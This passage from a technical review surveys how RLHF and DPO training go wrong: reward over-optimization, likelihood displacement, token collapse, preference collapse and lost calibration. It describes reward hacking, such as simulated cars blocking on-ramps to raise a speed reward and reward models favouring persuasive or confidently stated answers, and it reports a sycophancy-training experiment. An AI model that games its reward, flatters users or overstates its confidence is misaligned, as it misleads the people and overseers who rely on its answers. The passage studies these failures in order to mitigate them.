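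True value barely changes in these policies if it is light-tailed. "Catastrophic" therefore means that training achieves nothing, and the model need not end up worse than the base policy. Gui and colleagues found a similar result for best-of-N with Student's t errors. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit.

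The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that PPO would find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one built on a 1.4B model and the other a 7B model called Starling. On ordinary text from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were close to normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings that Starling overrates found none worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03.

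Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the harm from today's reward models. They could matter more if developers trained on other signals, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the current success of RLHF must depend partly on the kind of errors reward models make, because a KL penalty can't guarantee good results by itself.

### When learned reward and true value are correlated

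Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that doesn't depend on the exact distribution of errors. It uses the correlation ρ between learned reward and true value over the base policy's responses, and requires only that ρ is positive. They define reward hacking as optimizing a reward with positive ρ and ending up with lower true value than the base policy. In one of their simulations, average speed is a sensible reward for self-driving cars under normal driving, because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. But optimizing it teaches the cars to block the on-ramps so that the highway stays clear.

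Let g be the rise in average learned reward, in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far the policy has moved with the χ² divergence, the new policy's average of (new probability / base probability) − 1. They prove that

rise in true value ≥ (1/ρ) × (g − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

with the rise in true value also in standard deviations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve this to

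rise in true value ≥ ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

To see why, we can split true value into a part proportional to learned reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The first part rises by ρ × g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder can subtract at most the last term.

In the earlier example with a poor, a good and a persuasive response, ρ is 0.85. The first bound gives:

| β | Actual change in true value | Guaranteed change |
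|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.107 | at least +0.083 |
| 1.07 | +0.166 | at least +0.151 |
| 2 | −0.046 | at least −0.046 |

The improved bound equals the actual change in all three rows. With only three responses, the leftover part can vary in only one way, and here it does as much harm as possible.

For real language models, the guarantee covers only a small amount of optimization. Both bounds turn negative when (1 − ρ²) × χ² exceeds g². χ² is always at least exp(KL divergence) − 1, while g is at most √(2 × KL divergence) if the rewards are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.85, neither bound can guarantee an improvement beyond a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, which best-of-64 already reaches. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.7 nats. Measuring the correlation also requires responses with known true values.

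Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing χ² instead of KL divergence, because it penalizes rare responses much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that reached rewards above a million had a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its χ² divergence was about 100 million. They tested both penalties in RLHF, using a small reward model for training and a larger one to stand in for true value. The base policy scored 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Using a penalty mattered far more than which of the two they used. The difference between the two was smaller than the variation between KL-penalized runs, although the χ² runs were more consistent.

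### Ensembles and pessimism

If reward models make different mistakes, one may score a bad response highly while the others don't. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A 7B reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of them.

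The two cautious ensemble methods did not over-optimize under best-of-N, even at N = 12,500. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Simply averaging the reward models' scores still led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

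Using human comparisons, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles. Their reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining gave different responses the top score in best-of-16 more than half the time. Ensembles were more robust than single models, particularly when each member was pretrained separately, which is expensive. But some faults remained because every member shared them. Models trained for factual summaries made them too short, models trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

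The two results are consistent. If half the variance of a reward model's error is common to all members of an ensemble, averaging five members reduces the total variance by only 40%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 50%. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the model that supplied the labels also defined true value, so a bias in the labels couldn't count as an error.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make a reward model cautious without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from the reward. The error is larger on unusual responses, so those responses lose more reward. They tested this with a 3B Llama model on problems with known answers. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

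| Method of choosing the response | GSM8K (grade-school math) | MATH-500 (harder math) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution reduced the damage in every case, but ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response did even better on two of the three tests. That result reflects how poor this reward model was on those tests more than the value of combining the two signals. Typical answers are also a safe choice when a model is usually right or nearly right, but would be a worse one where the best answers are unusual.

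### Stopping early and collecting fresh labels

Early stopping keeps the gain the reward model can support but can't increase it, and someone has to notice when performance peaks. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much early stopping achieves. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. They used a stronger Claude model in place of a human expert, and the model being trained also served as the initial reward model.

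Training directly on the expert's scores showed how much improvement was possible. Training on the weaker reward model and stopping at the peak achieved 8% of that improvement for the stories and 39% for the plans. The peak came within a few hundred steps, but its timing varied between runs, so the expert had to check regularly to find it. In the experiments that updated the reward model only through its prompt, most of the expert's work went into these checks and into choosing between prompts. Stopping late was also harmful because over-optimization was hard to reverse.

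Fresh labels can raise the peak itself. Gao and colleagues worked out what their PPO formula implies if developers divide training into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on new labels before each one. Every round covers a distance of d/k, so adding up the k gains gives

total gain = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

This is b × d × log k more than a single round achieves. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. It must fail when the rounds become very short.

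Ye and Benton's results support collecting fresh labels, if the reward model can learn from them. For stories, fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's latest written judgments achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For the plans, it achieved all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. Putting the new feedback into the reward model's prompt instead never achieved more than about 35%, and updates after the first helped little. Over-optimization also began sooner when reward models learned only from the expert's scores, without the written reasoning.

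Only part of this improvement comes from fresh labels. The fine-tuned reward models had learned from the expert before training began, while the reward model in the early-stopping test had not. The same expert also gave the feedback and scored the results, so if it favored some bad habit in stories, fresh labels would have taught that habit faster and raised the scores.

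## Damage from the training method when the labels are sound

A training method can make a model worse even when every comparison is right. One problem with DPO is that its loss depends only on how far training widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely.

### When both responses become less likely

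Suppose a model must answer a question in one word, and in the only comparison, "No" is labeled better than "Never". The table gives the probability of each answer and the DPO loss at β = 1.

| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| What the rater wanted | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.336 |
| What can happen instead | 0.097 | 0.018 | 0.885 | 0.313 |

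The last row has the lowest loss, although the model now outputs "Yes" 88% of the time. "No" became 6 times less likely and "Never" 17 times less likely, and the loss depends only on the ratio between those changes. No comparison includes "Yes", so the loss does not limit its probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. It is benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes"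 to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was benign because variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained.

This happens because of how a network scores words. Its hidden state is a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far, and each word has its own list. To score a word, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list. Suppose each list has only one entry, for how negative the word is: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1, so a step of size 1 changes their scores by −2 and −3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. This step produces the last row of the table. The subtraction cancels most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining difference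 points toward "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). If H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and the rejected response, then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

They tested it by training on groups of 512 response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset rated by a language model. Each group had a different CHES score. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two responses in a pair didn't predict these changes.

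### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always beat a non-refusal, and a reward model decided between two responses of the same kind. Training on these preferences with DPO still cut the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

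The models already refused most requests, and for more than 70% of those requests, both responses in the training pair were refusals. The two responses in such a pair mean nearly the same thing, like "No" and "Never". Picking the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals didn't cause the problem. Training only on pairs of refusals also made the models refuse less.

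Training on better pairs solved the problem. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Training on responses from a variety of models, labeled by human raters, also avoided the displacement. A developer should expect displacement when one model writes both responses in each pair and nearly always gives the same kind of response.

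Razin and colleagues point out that likelihood displacement is often harmless, since DPO usually improves how well models follow instructions. Mathematics is riskier because few responses are correct, so probability lost by the preferred response is more likely to shift to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning.

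The likelihood of preferred responses can fall during training and still end up above its starting point. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the implicit reward of preferred responses under DPO rose and then dropped to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. The positive reward means that the preferred responses were still more likely than under the base policy.

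Developers can check for displacement after the first pass through the training data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in that pass kept losing it in each of the next three. The paper's alternative loss pulls a preferred response's probability back toward its base value more strongly the further it falls.

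A more common remedy is to add an SFT term, which rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability. This stopped refusals from falling, though it raised them less than filtering did. But in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO with such a term scored only about half as well as plain DPO on two measures of alignment.

### Preferences the model cannot fit

Filtering out similar pairs doesn't help if the model can't represent the right solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that in that case DPO can lower average true value even with unlimited correct comparisons and perfect optimization.

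Their example has three responses, A, B and C, worth 1, 2 and 0, and a base policy that gives each a third of the time. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can't make A more likely without making B less likely. Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. Raters correctly tend to prefer A, and DPO fits their choices by setting θ to about β. At β = 1:

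| | A (worth 1) | B (worth 2) | C (worth 0) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| RLHF with accurate rewards | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

RLHF does better with the same limited model because it first learns a reward for each response and then searches for the best policy the model can represent. DPO fits the comparisons directly, so when the model can't fit them all, the most frequent ones have the most influence. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have moved the model in the right direction. In practice, a reward model trained on few comparisons with B might also score B inaccurately, which would reduce some of RLHF's advantage.

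A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but it uses the same ones for every prompt, so it also has to compromise. The proof doesn't show how often the compromise does harm. When Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, its overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, rose from 25.4% to 27.1%. But its accuracy on history questions fell from 38.1% to 32.6%, and on law questions from 27.3% to 23.6%.

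Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers absorb the part of people's preferences that the model can't express, and a penalty keeps them from changing which policy is best. Accuracy rose to 39.3% overall, 47.4% in history and 34.5% in law. This is good evidence that the remedy works but weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because DPO could have lowered the history and law scores for other reasons.

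### One token, repeated

In the most extreme failures, a single token gains nearly all the probability that responses lose. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving by how severe the physical consequences would be. Their loss compares each response's average log-probability per token and, unlike DPO's, leaves out the base policy. On new lists, the model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote its own text, 96% of samples degenerated, mostly into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

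Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 lineages of base model, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original training length. Twelve of these each settled on a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Of the three that didn't collapse, two were trained for at most three times the original length.

The hidden states had all shifted in nearly the same direction, at every position in the text and in good and bad responses alike. In four collapsing runs, adding this shared shift to the base model lowered the scores of preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A loss that compares responses barely changes as the shift grows. Four tests show that the shift causes the collapse:

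- Adding only the shared shift to the base model's hidden states made the repeated token the top choice at nearly every position. Adding only the rest of what training had changed rarely did.
- Subtracting the shift from the hidden states when calculating the loss for rejected responses prevented the collapse in the main Llama-2 experiment.
- Adding the shift to an untrained base model while it was writing made it collapse on every test prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not.
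- Removing half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model cut the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0%. The model wrote normal text again, although it still didn't produce the answer format it was supposed to learn.

A token can dominate the output only if the shift raises its score by more than the lead that the base model gives its top token. If that lead is 17 nats, a boost of 10 has little visible effect, while a boost of 20 can make the model repeat the token throughout its output. A collapse therefore requires a ratio of boost to lead above 1, but that isn't always enough, since the ratio reached 2.75 in one lineage without a collapse.

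Losses differ in how large the gap gets before their push fades. With a logistic loss, the push falls to about 1% of its initial strength once the scaled gap reaches 5. The per-token ranking loss reaches that point at a gap of about 42 nats per token. DPO adds up the log-probabilities over a whole response, so at β = 10 and an average length of 182 tokens it reaches the same point at only 5 × 10 / 182 ≈ 0.3 nats per token. SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages over tokens and leaves out the base policy, falls in between. All the runs in this table used UltraFeedback, and a public reward model judged the samples.

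| Loss and starting model | Training length | Gap per token (nats) | Boost / lead | Degenerate samples | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
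| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

In the second row, the samples turned into strings of unrelated words rather than one repeated token, so tests for repetition miss the damage. Starting from an SFT model helped at the usual training length but not at three times that length. Across 17 runs on Llama-2-7B, the models that ranked new responses more accurately tended to write worse samples, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate. Developers who use these losses need to read samples as well as check ranking accuracy.

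The simplest protection is to use a loss that stops changing the model early, as DPO does at its usual setting. Adding the base policy to the per-token loss still left 99% of samples degenerate, so including the base policy isn't what protects DPO. Developers who need to rank whole lists can use Li and colleagues' method, which makes the loss insensitive to the shift and also penalizes the shift's size or its effect on token scores. This prevented collapse in four base models at up to three times the original training length, with little loss of ranking accuracy. At six times that length, some of the probability still moved in other ways in the two OLMo models tested. Adding only an SFT term was not enough, since one token still received 71% of the lost probability on the driving lists.

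### Why a split of opinion disappears

The KL penalty in RLHF does keep the policy close to the base policy, but this causes a distortion of its own when people have different tastes. Say 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, and a developer wants a model that suggests a drink to reflect that split. A perfect Bradley–Terry reward model gives tea log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 more reward. Putting this into the ideal solution gives

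odds of tea after training = odds under the base policy × (0.7/0.3)^β

| Base policy suggests tea | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | over 99.99% |

Only one of the six results matches the population. At β = 1, the model keeps the base policy's bias and may mostly suggest the less popular drink. At β = 10, a common setting, it almost never suggests coffee. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this extreme outcome preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. More labels can't prevent it, because the reward model is already perfect. Replacing KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family doesn't help either, because the base policy's odds remain in the formula. The same sharpening may help explain why some models become overconfident or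 less varied after preference training.

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the model's responses. The objective becomes

average of [r(y) − log(new probability of y)]

Let the target policy give each response a probability of exp(r(y)) / Z. Then r(y) = log(target probability of y) + log Z, and the objective equals

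log Z − KL divergence of the new policy from the target

This objective is highest when the new policy equals the target, which suggests tea 70% of the time regardless of what the base policy did. Xiao and colleagues also prove that, apart from adding terms that don't affect the optimum, no other penalty that depends only on a response's new probability makes the target optimal for every reward.

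But without the base policy, nothing rules out gibberish. Suppose ten sensible responses each have a reward of 5 and a million meaningless ones each have a reward of −5. The meaningless ones together get 82% of the probability because there are so many of them. When Xiao and colleagues tried the method on OPT-1.3B, the model had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity is usually low for natural text. Their practical version therefore uses the entropy bonus only for responses to which the base policy assigns a high enough probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

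They tested this version with reward models trained on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, measuring the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Entropy, the paper's measure of how varied the output is, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method was meant to preserve a range of views.

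A model can also match the split between individual texts without matching the split between opinions. If it has 10 ways to suggest tea and 30 equally good ways to suggest coffee, each tea text gets 7 units of probability for every 3 that a coffee text gets. Tea then gets 70 units in total and coffee gets 90, so the model suggests tea about 44% of the time instead of 70%.

Xiao and colleagues intend preference matching for prompts where the answer depends on opinion. If 30% of raters choose the wrong answer to a factual question, a model that matches them will be wrong 30% of the time, while strong optimization would make it nearly always right.

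## Loss of calibration

When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Strong optimization can reduce calibration by making a model give the same answer almost every time, even to a question it would otherwise have answered in several ways. The model often becomes more accurate, but its users can no longer tell which answers it was unsure about.

### What counts as confidence

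On a multiple-choice test, researchers can read off the probability a model assigns to each option. For longer answers, they can ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another. Stated confidence matters most to users because they see only the text.

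The usual measure of error is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If half of a model's answers have 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 55% accuracy, ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 points. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence helps identify mistakes. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence separates them. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

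When a model is overconfident in every bin, expected calibration error (ECE) is average confidence minus accuracy. Training that raises average confidence by 5 points therefore still lowers ECE if it raises accuracy by 10.

### Why reward sharpens probabilities

Pretraining encourages calibration because it penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a base model gives one of two answers a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The paper assumes, plausibly, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy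 to learn. An adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

Reward has no such balancing effect. If the model gives the favorite answer with probability q, its average accuracy is 0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Even a perfect reward for correctness therefore pushes the model toward putting all its probability on that answer.

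A learned reward makes a calibrated model overconfident when it favors the answer the model already prefers. Say the model gives an answer 60% of the time, and that answer's learned reward is 1 higher than the alternative's. At an optimization pressure of β = 2, which is a KL penalty coefficient of 1/β = 0.5, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of 1.5 by e², or 7.39, so the model gives the answer 92% of the time. Such answers are still right only 60% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 32 percentage points. The same change also raises the accuracy of the model's responses from 52% to 58%, because it gives the less likely answer less often.

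### Before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contained the best-known early comparison, in which GPT-4 was worse calibrated after RLHF than before. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. The later evidence comes mostly from open models.

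Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among 50 sampled answers to each question in more than 650 combinations of model, test and answer style. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was trained on preferences from an AI judge. Calibration can also suffer without preference training. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident because their most common answer was usually right but often only slightly more common than the others.

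In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and fully trained versions of six models on MMLU, using the probabilities of all four options. They ran the trained versions both as plain text predictors and in the chat format that users see.

| Model | ECE: base | ECE: trained, plain text | ECE: trained, chat format | Accuracy: base → trained, chat format |
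|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. In each family, the smaller model lost more calibration. The comparison covers everything after pretraining, so it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

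Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the loss of calibration to preference collapse, the tendency of strong optimization to turn a majority preference into a near-certain one. They argue that a model that learns to favor one response in a pair so heavily will also put nearly all its probability on one option in a multiple-choice question, whether or not it is right. This agrees with the arithmetic above, but they didn't vary the amount of collapse to see whether calibration changed with it. They also call the problem universal, although they note that Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests. They left it out and studied four models chosen partly for their poor calibration, with ECEs between 14 and 20 points.

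### Reward models that favor high stated confidence

A model states its confidence in text, so a reward model can score that statement like any other. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took response pairs from RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and added a line with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, even if the response was bad. Ordinary preference data rarely contains such scores, so the reward models may have generalized from raters' preference for assertive answers, but Leng and colleagues didn't test where the bias came from.

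Researchers who tested ordinary PPO on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B concluded that it makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They tested Llama-3-8B on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and PPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence in 9 of the 12 cases. On GSM8K with reasoning, ECE fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points because accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average stated confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. When Mistral-7B answered without step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised ECE on five of the six datasets, but always by less than 2 points.

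The reward model's bias did more damage when some training prompts asked for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues added this request, which was absent from the ordinary runs, to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. Llama's ECE was then higher than before PPO in 9 of the 12 cases. On SciQ, a set of science questions, AUROC for direct answers fell from 0.61 to 0.50, so the stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

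Newer models are still overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap was wider on harder questions. The paper suggests that RLHF may contribute, but the 9-point gap alone can't show how much of the overconfidence existed before RLHF.

### Is human feedback the cause?

Models can lose calibration in the same way without any human raters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was the correct training label and the rejected one was a random wrong option or, on two tasks, an empty string. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and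 GRPO made calibration worse, which rater bias could not have caused. When the correct label wins every comparison, DPO can always fit the data better by widening the reward gap between the two responses.

Reward training can leave a model's existing overconfidence in place rather than add to it. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models trained with GRPO were about 3% more accurate on average than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but most of their predictions stayed close to 100% confidence, as they had been before training. Supervised fine-tuning made the models' confidence more reliable.

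Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. On one competition test, average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. To isolate overconfidence, they also calculated an error from only those bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. These are the averages over five tests:

| Measure of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Error in overconfident bins | AUROC |
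|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 31.1 | 31.2 | 0.80 |
| Token probabilities | After | 60.4% | 24.8 | 36.2 | 0.75 |
| Stated | Before | 46.4% | 43.5 | 42.6 | 0.61 |
| Stated | After | 57.4% | 37.2 | 36.3 | 0.53 |

Ma and colleagues emphasize that overconfidence in token probabilities rose by 5 points. But ordinary ECE fell, and for stated confidence both ECE and overconfidence fell, because accuracy improved so much. Under the published formula, the error in overconfident bins can't exceed ECE, yet it does after training, so the reported figures must weight the bins differently. AUROC dropped for both measures of confidence, which is clearer evidence of harm.

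The choice of algorithm can affect calibration as much as the reward does. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the chances of random events with known probabilities. GRPO ended with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 24 points, while PPO and RLOO stayed below 1. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, and removing that division also brought ECE below 1. This is probably because the division makes every update about the same size. If an event happens 70% of the time, seven updates in ten push the prediction up and three push it down. A good scoring rule balances them by penalizing the rare misses more as confidence rises, but when updates are equal in size, the more frequent upward ones push the prediction too high.

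Training for sycophancy might also damage calibration, but the evidence so far is very weak. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with a scripted reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers and using confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the trained model's expected calibration error was 10.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the starting model and 9.9 for a model trained on correct trivia answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41). The results don't support the "collapse" in the title, but they don't rule out harm, because the 95% intervals were about 5 points wide. The training may also have changed little, since the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training.

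The chat format is another source of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense inserted each possible answer to a question into the conversation, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and then asked for the model's confidence. The same answers received 16 to 27 points more confidence when they appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. When each of the four mutually exclusive options appeared as the model's own answer, the confidences added up to between 198% and 315%. Sycophancy would produce the opposite bias, with more confidence in the user's answers. The experiment doesn't show whether preference training created the bias, because it didn't compare stages of training.

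### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in 2025, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount, that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. On a four-option question, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If a right answer instead earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should abstain unless it is at least 75% sure.

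Training on checked answers usually uses the same scoring as these benchmarks. Human raters can also encourage guessing if they mark refusals down more than errors, as crowdworkers did in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

A model that guesses can still be calibrated if it reports 25% confidence in guesses that are right a quarter of the time. But when the score ignores stated confidence, training doesn't reward the model for stating it accurately. Scores that include confidence also need careful design. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes ranging from those that favor underconfidence to those that favor overconfidence, and finds that models tend to acquire the bias their scheme favors.

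### Repairs after training

Temperature scaling is the easiest way to recalibrate answer probabilities. It divides all the log-probabilities by a number T, chosen using questions with known answers, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so the accuracy of the top answer stays the same.

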